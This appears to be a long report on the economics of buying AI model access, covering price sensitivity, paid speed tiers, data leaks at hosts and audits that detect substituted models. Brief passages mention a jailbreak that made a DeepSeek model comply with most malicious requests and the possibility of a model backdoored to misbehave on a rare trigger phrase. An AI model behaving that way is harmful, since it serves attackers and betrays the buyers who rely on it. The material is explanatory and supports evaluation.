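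A discount on one platform can also attract customers who were already buying the same model elsewhere. 杨, in *GPT-5.6 Sol独家限时半价，SemiAnalysis解读*, reports that OpenAI offered Sol at half price from mid-August to 18 September, only through OpenRouter and Vercel. A developer who moved from OpenAI's own API to get the discount would look like a new customer in OpenRouter's data. The research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the two platforms handle a tiny part of OpenAI's usage but supply most of the public data on market share, so the sale could make OpenAI look more successful than it was. OpenAI passed Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter in the week of 7 September, during the sale.

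### When a new model arrives

New model releases also show which products customers treat as alternatives. Demirer and colleagues plotted daily tokens for several new models and the five most popular existing ones, from 20 days before each release to 20 days after.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately by nearly as many tokens as the new model gained. The release had little effect on use of OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced 3.7 in much the same way, though many customers kept using 3.7. They may have found it suited their work better, or they may not have got around to switching.

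Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, on 5 February. No other popular model lost noticeable use, and the platform's total tokens grew in line with the new model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another cheap model, also had little visible effect on its rivals. The effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, is harder to judge. Growth in the use of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 flattened around its release, but there was no sudden break, and Google had already offered a limited version for about ten days.

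The biggest launch was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in late August, helped by a period when Roo Code, a popular coding app, offered it free. Use of rival models continued on its previous trends, so xAI's rise in market share that month came mostly from additional tokens on the platform. Google and Anthropic lost share, but use of their models did not drop suddenly.

On this evidence, a better model at the same price mostly replaces the maker's previous one, while a cheap model adds use. That fits the idea that some work becomes worth automating only when the price is low enough. But the added use was measured only on OpenRouter, and some of the customers who arrived with Grok or Gemini may have been using other models elsewhere. A 20-day window also misses customers who take months to switch. OpenRouter was growing so fast that rivals might have grown even faster without the new models. When the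 researchers marked every major release on a chart of total tokens, only Grok Code Fast 1 stood out from the trend, so the evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash added use is weaker than the evidence for Grok.

The results look different on Microsoft's Azure, where customers tend to be larger and mostly use OpenAI models. The share of firms using the two most popular existing models was roughly flat until OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, then dropped steeply.

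### The fall in average price in 2026

From early January to late November 2026, the average price per million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14. Paid tokens rose 52 times and spending rose 8.4 times. Putting these totals into the formula gives

ln(52) ÷ ln(0.16) ≈ −2.2

An elasticity of −2.2 would mean that every 10% price cut raises spending by about 13%, so price cuts would easily pay for themselves. Many people interpret similar figures this way. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, describing rising AI spending as the Jevons paradox in action. The figures behind this cover different periods: token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending has doubled since late 2025.

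The calculation treats the fall in price as the cause of the growth in use, but the average price depends on what customers buy as well as on what sellers charge. According to 凤凰网, OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall to customers reusing cached input, 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 16% to a larger share of input tokens, and only about 3% to new models launching at lower prices. The remaining fifth presumably includes cuts in the list prices of existing models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar change on Vercel's gateway, where the average price fell by 23.2% in August, the month open-weight models first processed most of its tokens.

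With caching, more use can lower the average price. Suppose a customer sends a model 1 million fresh tokens a day at $1 per million, then builds an agent that also re-reads 9 million cached tokens a day at $0.10 per million. Token use rises tenfold, the daily bill rises from $1.00 to $1.90, and the average price falls from $1.00 to $0.19 per million. The formula gives an elasticity of −1.4, although neither price has changed.

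OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached input grew from about 60% of agents' tokens in January to just under 90% in September. Cached input is much cheaper than fresh input, so this change alone would have cut agents' average price per token by about half if output was 1% of their tokens in both months. Customers saved money when they cached text they would have sent anyway, but any extra cached text lowered the average without making anything cheaper.

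People's requests depend much less on caching than agents' requests do. Between the weeks of 5 January and 9 November, the average price people paid fell by half, from $0.82 to $0.41 per million tokens, while the average for agents fell by 88%, from $1.00 to $0.12. Some of the fall for people still came from switching to cheaper models.

Demand also grew for reasons unrelated to price. Agents became capable enough to run for long periods, and each agent request contains far more text than a person's. Some of this growth would have happened at January's prices, but the formula attributes all of it to the price cuts.

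EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's own measure of price elasticity, written as a positive number, was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. Customers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have dropped by more than three-quarters in six months. The second-quarter figure more likely reflects the rapid spread of agents, which increased use regardless of prices. In the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39% but spending did not grow. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have started watching their AI bills more closely.

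The autumn figure of 1.2 is close to the 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, but neither is evidence for the other. Their regression compares hosts of the same model on the same day, while OpenRouter's measure covers a whole platform, where customers, models and kinds of work change over time. OpenRouter's measure also excludes free models, subscriptions and customers who use their own accounts with a host.

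## What speed is worth to buyers

Buyers also compare suppliers on speed, and the leading makers now sell it separately. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged four times as much for fast service on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, as for the same work delivered within a day.

### How long a request takes

A buyer waits first for the model to begin its answer (latency) and then for it to write the rest at some number of tokens per second (throughput), so

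response time = latency + output tokens ÷ throughput

For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis measured a latency of 2.46 seconds and a throughput of 54 tokens per second. Vercel lists a median of 1.1 seconds and 84 tokens per second for the fast version on its gateway. The table applies the formula to a chat reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, and to an agent that makes 100 calls one after another. The agent's calls are either 862 tokens, the average for agent requests on OpenRouter in October, or 100 tokens, to represent short steps such as opening a file.

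| GPT-6 Astra | One 400-token chat reply | 100 agent calls of 862 tokens | 100 agent calls of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9 seconds | 30.7 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Fast | 5.9 seconds | 18.9 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

One extra second of latency makes little difference to someone reading a chat reply, but it adds 100 seconds to the agent's run. At standard speed, latency accounts for 13% of the time in the run with long calls and 57% in the run with short ones. The agent also has to wait for its tools, such as software tests, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait.

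The two rows aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis measured latency with the model set to low reasoning effort and throughput with it set to maximum. Vercel's customers re-read nearly all their input from the cache, which probably shortened their wait. Reasoning can also matter more than either number. If a model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before its answer, a user at standard speed waits an extra 37 seconds for the answer to begin.

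The value of extra speed also depends on whether it comes from throughput or latency. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that gives Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times the throughput, and says the benefit is mainly in throughput rather than latency. If a model with the standard figures above got the full increase with no change in latency, the agent with long calls would finish 2.1 times as fast, but the agent with short calls only 1.3 times as fast.

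Buyers can also save time by asking for less text. Halving the output of each long call would cut the standard run from 30.7 to 17.4 minutes, slightly less time than the fast version takes. It would also lower the bill, whereas the fast version doubles it. However, a model that reasons less may make more mistakes.

### Why popular hosts slow down

A host can complete only so many requests per second, and requests arrive unevenly, so some have to wait. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one machine handles requests one at a time, they arrive at random and the work each needs varies randomly. The average request then takes

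time = 1 ÷ (capacity − load)

where capacity is the number of requests the machine could finish per second and load is the number that arrive.

A new request waits for the N requests already there and then takes its own turn, so its total time averages (N + 1) ÷ capacity. N equals the load multiplied by the time each request stays. Substituting this for N and solving for time gives the formula.

For a machine that can finish ten requests per second:

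| Requests arriving per second | Average time per request |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 9 | 1 second |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds |

Going from 5 to 9 requests per second makes the average request take five times as long, and going from 9 to 9.9 multiplies that time by ten. A host that wins many new customers without adding machines can therefore go from quick to very slow within a small range of load.

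Real hosts process many requests at once, so the formula shows the general relationship but doesn't give actual waits. A busy host may delay new requests, which raises latency, or run more of them on each chip at once, which lowers the throughput of each request. It can also refuse requests. When a customer exceeds the limits on Anthropic's fast service, Anthropic returns an error with the time to wait before trying again.

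A host may be slow because it is popular, which complicates any comparison of speed with popularity. This made the throughput result in Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data hard to interpret.

### The same model at different speeds

In the same data, hosts of identical open-weight models differed widely in speed. Across models and days from March to December 2025, about a quarter of host latencies were within 50% of the lowest for the same model and day, while 14% were more than five times the lowest. Throughput varied about as much, with 14% of hosts more than five times as fast as the slowest.

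A fivefold gap in latency can amount to less than a second per call. If the fastest host starts answering in 0.2 seconds and another takes 1 second, a chat user waits 0.8 seconds longer for each reply, and an agent that makes 100 calls in a row waits 80 seconds longer.

Hosts with higher throughput charged more, but there was no statistically significant link between price and latency. Buyers may care more about throughput than latency, or the machines and software that deliver it may cost more to run. Some hosts specialize in speed. Cerebras, for instance, designs its own chips and advertises itself as the fastest.

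Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied speed differences in a mostly Chinese market in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* They work for AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among hosts. They used a sample of its logs from October to December 2025, along with price lists, continuous speed measurements and tests of each host's interface. The service listed 29 hosts, and most charged within 5% of the model maker's own price for popular models. The hosts differed far more in speed than in price.

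The study used the logs to estimate how much customers gained from routing, compared with buying directly from the model's maker:

- Routing about 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost 4,577 yuan. The same tokens would have cost 7,355 yuan at the official price, so routing saved 37.8%.
- On about one million requests for DeepSeek-V3.2, average throughput was about 90% higher with routing than with DeepSeek's own service. The gain was largest for answers of more than 1,000 tokens.

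The study reports cost for one model and throughput for the other, so these estimates don't show that a buyer can have both gains at once. The saving on Qwen also can't be typical, because most hosts in the market match the official price. It came to roughly $400 over 1.5 million requests, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time.

The comparison with the official service also overstates the benefit of routing. A buyer who picked the cheapest suitable host and stayed there might have saved nearly as much, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't count the cost of failed or repeated requests. They didn't check that the answers were equally good, though the cheapest or fastest host may have been running a compressed copy of the model. They acknowledge these limits and their employer's interest in the result.

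The researchers' figures on slow responses fit the queueing formula better than the idea that popularity alone slows a host. Some hosts handled more than a million calls with under 0.3% slow, while others had nearly 5% slow on fewer calls. The researchers didn't publish their threshold for "slow", so these percentages are useful only for comparing hosts. In the formula, delay depends on the gap between capacity and load, so a large host with spare machines can stay fast.

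Hosts also got faster with practice. For several models, latency was lower in the last week of the study than in the first week after the host listed the model. A buyer who tested hosts only at launch could be avoiding one that is now among the fastest.

### What suppliers charge for speed

OpenAI's price list gives the clearest view of what speed sells for, because it offers the same model at several speeds. These are its prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra:

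| Service | Input | Output | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, within 24 hours | $4.00 | $20 | 0.5 times |
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 | 0.6 times |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 | $28 | 0.7 times |
| Standard | $8.00 | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $16.00 | $80 | 2 times |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $24.00 | $120 | 3 times |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $48.00 | $240 | 6 times |

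OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* describes the cheapest service, in which a buyer uploads a file of requests and collects the answers within 24 hours. Anthropic has a similar service, and its rate card lists batch work on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with limited availability, at half the standard price.

A buyer saves 30% by accepting a two-hour delay, but only another 20 percentage points by waiting up to 22 hours more. The seller probably gains most from moving work out of the busiest minutes. On AI Ping, requests peaked at around 3 to 4 p.m. and were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. In the queueing example, moving one request per second away from a machine that receives 9.5 would cut the average time for the remaining requests from 2 seconds to 0.67.

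Batch service suits large sets of independent jobs, such as labeling 100,000 documents overnight. It is nearly useless for an agent whose next request depends on the last answer. If each call can take up to 24 hours, a run of 100 sequential calls could take 100 days.

At the other end of the list, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI suggests using it to diagnose system failures, spot fraud and answer customers by phone, tasks in which someone is waiting or losses grow by the minute. But faster writing has diminishing returns. If latency stayed at 2.46 seconds per call, the 100-call agent run would take 6 minutes instead of 30.7, only about five times as fast, and latency would take up two-thirds of those 6 minutes.

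Whether fast service is worth buying depends on who is waiting. The rule resembles the one for choosing between models:

worth paying if the value of an hour saved > extra cost ÷ hours saved

With 90% of its input cached, the run of 100 long calls on GPT-6 Astra costs about $22.70 at standard rates. Fast service doubles the bill and saves 11.8 minutes, so the buyer pays about $115 per hour saved. That may be reasonable for an engineer who can do nothing else until the agent finishes, but the time saved is worth much less to one who works on something else in the meantime.

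The same run costs $7.53 on Opus 5.5, and fast service doubles that too. If its standard speed matched Astra's and fast mode delivered the full 2.5-fold increase, the buyer would save 16 minutes at about $28 per hour saved. The difference between $28 and $115 comes from token prices and the actual speedup, which buyers have to measure on their own work.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended. It warns against switching partway through a conversation. The two speeds have separate caches, so the first fast request is billed at the full uncached rate for everything the model has read so far. For an agent with 85,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5, that is about $0.68, compared with $0.03 to re-read the same text from the fast cache.

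The premium for speed has fallen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, fast mode cost six times the standard rate when it launched on Claude Opus 4.6, for the same promised 2.5-fold increase in speed. Anthropic now charges twice the standard rate for fast mode on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It may have found a cheaper way to provide the speed, or too few customers may have been willing to pay six times as much.

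Paying for speed does not always guarantee it. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises 99.9% uptime on every model it covers. It also promises more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, but makes no such promise for any GPT-6 model. If a customer's use rises too quickly, OpenAI may send the extra requests to standard processing. A company that runs a phone service on the newest models therefore needs a plan for slower replies even if it pays for fast mode.

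### Whether delay drives customers away

A company that pays double for faster service must think the time saved on that piece of work is worth at least the extra cost. These price lists show what sellers ask for fast service, but not how many companies buy it.

AI Ping's customers seem to want speed. Li and colleagues report that 77.1% of default routing settings put performance first. But when most hosts charge nearly the same price, choosing the fastest costs little extra, so this doesn't show how much those customers would pay for speed. The figure also counts settings rather than requests, so a rarely used account has the same weight as a busy one.

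Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% longer wait goes with about 1% fewer tokens, but the true effect of delay could be larger or smaller. Popular hosts slow down, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. On the other hand, some of the lost tokens may only reflect OpenRouter's router favoring faster hosts. The estimate also can't show whether people ask fewer questions when every host is slow.

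A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. A host could delay replies to randomly chosen customers and compare their use with everyone else's over the following weeks. None of the figures above comes from such a test. The test would need to measure use by people and agents separately, because a person may give up on a slow chatbot within seconds, while an agent keeps working and its owner may not notice the delay until a deadline passes.

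## Trust in the supplier

Buyers can read a supplier's prices and time its answers, but they can't see inside its data center. They have to trust that the supplier handles their data as promised, serves the model it advertises, and will keep that model unchanged and available. They also have to trust that the model's maker is competent and honest. Cheap tests can now check some of this, mainly whether the supplier serves the advertised model.

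### What happens to the buyer's data

A prompt may contain source code, customer records or passwords, and a host normally needs the readable text to run the model. Many hosts offer zero data retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after a request finishes.

Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the security company Dragos tested such promises in 2026 by planting bait in about two million prompts and sending them to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of a link or key showed which prompt someone had read.

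Attackers were stealing data from three hosts, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers in the largest breach took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and, within hours, tried some of the keys planted in them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a zero-retention flag. Deleting prompts on schedule does not protect them from an intruder who copies them as they arrive.

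Some leaks happened without an intruder. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, sellers could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. The systems of a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, then explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them and visited some automatically. It switched this off where it had confirmed the problem and said it had found no sign that prompts had reached third parties. Large American suppliers also opened links after a request.

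The gateway OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each being one model at one host), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Buyers can check their own settings. By default, OpenRouter can send requests to hosts that may store data, and a customer has to change this setting to exclude those hosts or to use only zero-retention endpoints. Opting out of training still allows hosts that keep prompts without training on them.

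Buyers can also plant their own bait. If a fraction f of prompts reaches someone who tries the keys, the chance that at least one of n planted keys gives the leak away is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one prompt in a thousand leaks this way, 1,000 keys have a 63% chance of revealing it and 3,000 have a 95% chance. These figures apply if leaks are spread evenly over time. The October thefts came in short bursts, so keys sent over several months would be more likely to catch such an attacker than the same number sent in one afternoon. Even if nobody uses the keys, the buyer can't be sure the prompts are safe, because a thief may read the prompts without using the keys.

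The location of the servers, and often of the host's headquarters, determines which governments can demand a buyer's data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid suppliers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or sharing them with others, but the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A foreign buyer will rarely learn whether a government has used its legal powers to get the buyer's data.

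### Whether the model is the one advertised

A host can make money by serving a cheaper model without telling customers. If it sends a tenth of its requests to a model that costs a fifth as much to run, its running costs fall by 8%, and customers are unlikely to notice from reading the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution" when it affects only some requests and "substitution" when it affects all of them. Honest hosts also alter models, for instance by running a compressed copy or adding their own instructions to each request.

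Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. The buyer collects answers from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and measures how similar the texts are to each other:

difference = similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

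If both sets come from the same model, an answer from one resembles answers from the other as much as it resembles its own set, and the result is close to zero. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. Of the 31 endpoints tested, which sold four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. The test also detects compression and other changes that a host may consider harmless, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the host was cheating.

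*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate a diluted model from an honest host's unusual settings. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs each answer through its own copy of the advertised model, which shows how improbable the model finds each token. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (surprise in the answer − surprise expected from the model) ÷ standard deviation

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. An honest host that uses a different temperature shifts all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the temperature in its calculation until the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a bell curve, about 0.3 honest answers in 200 would score that high. A host that used the wrong model for 10% of requests would return about 20 such answers in 200, and many of them should score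 above 3. To allow for other honest settings, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 configurations and flags a host only if its count exceeds the highest threshold among them.

On 26 apparently honest endpoints on OpenRouter, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests and 10% dilution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. The median detection rate was 99%, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Under the same rules, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10% dilution in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

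The new test can miss a substitute because of the way a host serves it. When the substitute was an older release of Alibaba's Qwen, taken from Alibaba's own platform and called with ordinary user settings, the test caught none of the 10% dilution, even with 400 requests. It caught 69% when the same release came from another host.

False alarms also matter when cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints serve a diluted model and the audit catches all five. If all 95 honest endpoints had the worst false-alarm rate, 6.9%, the audit would also flag six or seven of them, so fewer than half of the flagged endpoints would be serving a diluted model. Repeating the audit with new prompts would clear nearly all the honest ones.

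*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it can't check a reseller of Claude or GPT. The method that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* needs only answers from a trusted source, such as the maker's own API, for comparison. They ask a model many times to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models favor different options, so the answers can help identify the model. They tested each of 16 models as a secret replacement for each of the other 15, 240 pairs in all, and report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

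For each question, the audit computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both endpoints behaved identically. It then combines the p-values so that one very small value dominates. With equal weights, p-values of 0.0001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 combine to about 0.0005. This helps when two models give similar answers to questions about numbers and letters but different answers to questions about colors.

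Miao and colleagues warn that a flagged reseller may be serving the right model with extra instructions or a search tool. A dishonest reseller could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model. Buyers would find this hard to rule out, but they could make it harder to do by using test questions that resemble their normal requests.

People who use a chat app have even less information for checking which model they are using. They can't choose the settings, and the app usually shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a model's identity from those summaries alone.

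### Whether it will stay the same and stay available

An endpoint that passes an audit may serve something different a month later. Li and colleagues argue that a buyer of a hosted open-weight model is buying one host's service at a particular time, since hosts differ in how much text they accept and how they handle errors. Some hosts returned the wrong error code or an empty error message, which can prevent a program from determining whether to retry.

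Buyers can detect many changes to a model by storing its answers and asking the same questions again later. A weekly audit at Miao and colleagues' highest price would cost about $2.50 a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also raise two or three false alarms a year, and a real alarm wouldn't show what had changed.

Some buyers seem to value a model that doesn't change. On the routing service AI Ping, customers kept using Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen models came out. Li and colleagues suggest that a version that has passed a company's own tests becomes a safe baseline, although their data can't confirm this reason.

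Buyers can look up a host's past uptime, but they have to trust the host to stay reliable. A 99.9% uptime guarantee, like the one OpenAI gives for its fast service, still allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A maker can retire a closed model, and a government can force one off the market, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Open-weight models have a clear advantage here because buyers who download the weights can keep running the same model for years.

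### Whether the maker is competent and honest

Benchmarks measure how well a model performs tasks, and outside evaluations can reveal some of its weaknesses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for bypassing safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An American agency has a stake in that comparison, but other researchers can repeat the test because DeepSeek's weights are public.

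No test can show everything a model learned in training. A maker could train a model to behave badly only when it sees a rare phrase, and a test of a few hundred ordinary questions would almost certainly not reveal that behavior.

Buyers can also look at how a supplier behaves after something goes wrong. OpenRouter's announcement links to public notices from three hosts, Novita, Phala and Together AI, and notes that not every affected host had published one. Together AI's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July. A buyer who avoids every host with a published incident may choose one that didn't disclose an incident or, like the three that Dragos warned, didn't know it had a problem.

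### The premium that capability doesn't explain

Because buyers can check so little, economists try to infer trust from prices. They usually predict a model's price from its measured qualities and treat the difference between the actual and predicted price as the value of everything unmeasured. Demirer and colleagues estimate in a price regression that open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with the same test score. If buyers cared only about scores and price, few would have kept paying for the closed models, so they may have been paying partly for trust in the makers.

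Many things besides trust could leave the same remainder. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year more for a closed model, and a data leak would cost it $5 million. Safer handling of data would justify the premium if it cut the yearly chance of a leak by two percentage points. But the firm's bill would be the same if it were paying for responsive phone support or for better results on work that benchmarks don't cover, or if it had never reviewed a choice it made two years ago.

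The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, compares this remainder to the "latent demand" that the economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo found among stock investors. Measurable facts about companies and investors explained only about a fifth of the variation in American stock returns, and the economists could not say what made up the rest. In the blogger's regression, adding the maker's identity explained another 13% of the variation in model prices, more than the 10% that test scores explain alone. The blogger interprets this as the effect of brand, which goes too far because a maker's identity also reflects any quality that the tests miss and what its models cost to run.

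Comparing sellers of the same model removes most of these differences. Cloud marketplaces handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, although customers can often get the same list price by buying directly. This suggests that firms value buying from a supplier they already have a contract with. Trust is probably part of the reason, and so is the convenience of a single invoice.

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much the preference for closed models cost buyers. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens in their OpenRouter data, at about six times the price of open ones. Those figures imply that closed models took about 96% of the money, close to the 95% of revenue cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers had switched to an open model wherever one was both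 cheaper and better on benchmarks, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They scaled this up to a saving of about $24.8 billion across the market in 2025.

The saving is real only if benchmarks measure what those customers needed. Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers stayed because of switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information. Aubakirova and Midha, who studied the same platform, wrote that large companies seemed insensitive to price for "trusted frontier models". Their evidence was that an expensive Claude model had very high usage, but they had no record of why customers chose it.

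### What happened in 2026

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year, even though most of the cheap ones came from young Chinese companies that Western buyers had little reason to trust more than before. If distrust had been the main thing holding these models back, their share should have grown slowly in 2026. 凤凰网 reports that the seven Chinese companies among the ten largest open-weight makers had 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the period, compared with 83% over the whole year. That is roughly 65% of all tokens on the platform. According to Yicai Global, by 22 November Chinese models had processed more tokens than all others combined for 30 weeks in a row.

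The timing suggests that unmeasured quality made up much of the remainder in 2025. OpenRouter attributes the surge partly to open-weight models becoming able to run as agents, an ability the older benchmarks barely measured. In the regression, a customer who refused a cheap model because it kept losing track of a long task would have looked the same as one who distrusted its maker.

Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight tokens but only 31% of open-weight spending, or about 8% of all spending. The figures fit two explanations. Customers may have reserved closed models for work where a leak or mistake would be expensive, which would be a kind of trust in the suppliers. They may also have found closed models better at the hardest work.

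OpenRouter's customers were probably less cautious than most. In November, American businesses on Ramp put only 1% of their AI spending into open-weight models. The 2026 data are good evidence that distrust doesn't stop developers from using a capable, cheap model, but weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

### Where a model comes from and where it runs

An American developer can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China, since any host can run an open-weight model. The risks depend partly on who trained the model and partly on who runs it:

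| | Chinese maker's own service | Same model at an American host | Same model on the buyer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | The maker | The host, and any company it forwards them to | The buyer |
| Whose government can most easily demand them | China's | The United States' | The buyer's own |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The maker | The host | The buyer |
| Weaknesses from training | Present | Present | Present |

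If an American company hosted the DeepSeek model that failed the jailbreak test, its service would have the same weakness unless the company added its own filters. But DeepSeek can't read prompts that stay on the American host's machines.

Buyers can't always tell whether a host forwards their prompts to another company. Atlas Cloud resells MiniMax's models, and after the Dragos findings it advised customers who had used three of them to treat any password or key they had sent as exposed. Novita also published a notice about MiniMax requests. OpenRouter is now checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to other companies. A buyer who wants certainty can run the model on its own hardware, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list cost $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

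Government bans have mostly targeted the Chinese companies' own services. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store in late January 2025. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind it to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan told government agencies not to use it, and Australia ordered its removal from government devices. Texas banned it from state devices, and South Korea halted new downloads until April while it examined how the app handled personal data.

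An Italian company could still download DeepSeek's weights or buy the same model from an American host. Allowing this was reasonable for the Italian and Korean authorities because their complaint was about personal data, which would no longer go to DeepSeek. A government worried about hidden behavior in the model would have to restrict the weights as well.

Other rules apply regardless of a model's country of origin. Taiwan's Executive Yuan issued guidelines in October 2023 that bar its staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, but allow some use of models that run on the government's own premises once it has confirmed that the setup is secure. Under Hong Kong's guide of July 2026, officials should not enter classified or personal data into outside AI platforms. Rules like these would have protected officials' data from all the leaks that Dragos found, including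 those at hosts with no connection to DeepSeek.

### What buyers say and what they do

Surveys ask buyers for their reasons, but the answers often predict behavior poorly. In early 2024 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 70 business leaders about their use of AI. Sarah Wang and Shangda Xu (2024) report in *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* that 46% preferred open-weight models, and that nearly 60% would use more of them or switch to them once these models roughly matched closed ones. Some aimed to split their use evenly between the two. More than two years later, Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models handled 19% of enterprises' tokens and received 4% of their spending.

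The leaders may have meant what they said. Their condition was that open-weight models match closed ones, and many may feel this hasn't happened yet for their work. The two samples also cover different companies. Still, a forecast based on the survey would have been far too high for the business market, and one based on the weak demand of 2025 would have been far too low for OpenRouter.

Concern about data can also push buyers either toward open-weight models or away from them. Wang and Xu found that control, including the security of a company's own data, was a leading reason to want open-weight models, because a firm can run them itself. Demirer and colleagues list privacy among the possible reasons customers avoided open-weight models, which on OpenRouter usually ran on a lesser-known company's machines. Both kinds of buyer would look the same in a survey that asked only whether privacy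 matters.

Consumers show a similar gap. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Someone can doubt a chatbot's answers and still find it useful for planning a meal, or use it because an employer expects it.

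The Dragos findings were a small test of how developers react to actual bad news. Dragos published them on 19 November, and OpenRouter announced its removals on 22 November. In the week beginning 23 November, open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens, up from 73% two weeks earlier. Yicai Global reports that in the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models among the nine most used processed 6.7% fewer tokens than the week before, while the platform's total rose 8.2%. But more than half of that week had passed before Dragos published, so something else may have caused the fall. One week is a short time to change a supplier, and agents keep sending requests whether or not their owners have read the news. Customers could also have moved to a safer host without changing models. That wouldn't affect the share of open-weight tokens, but it would show up in token counts for each host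 before and after the announcement.

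## How many suppliers buyers use, and what changing one costs

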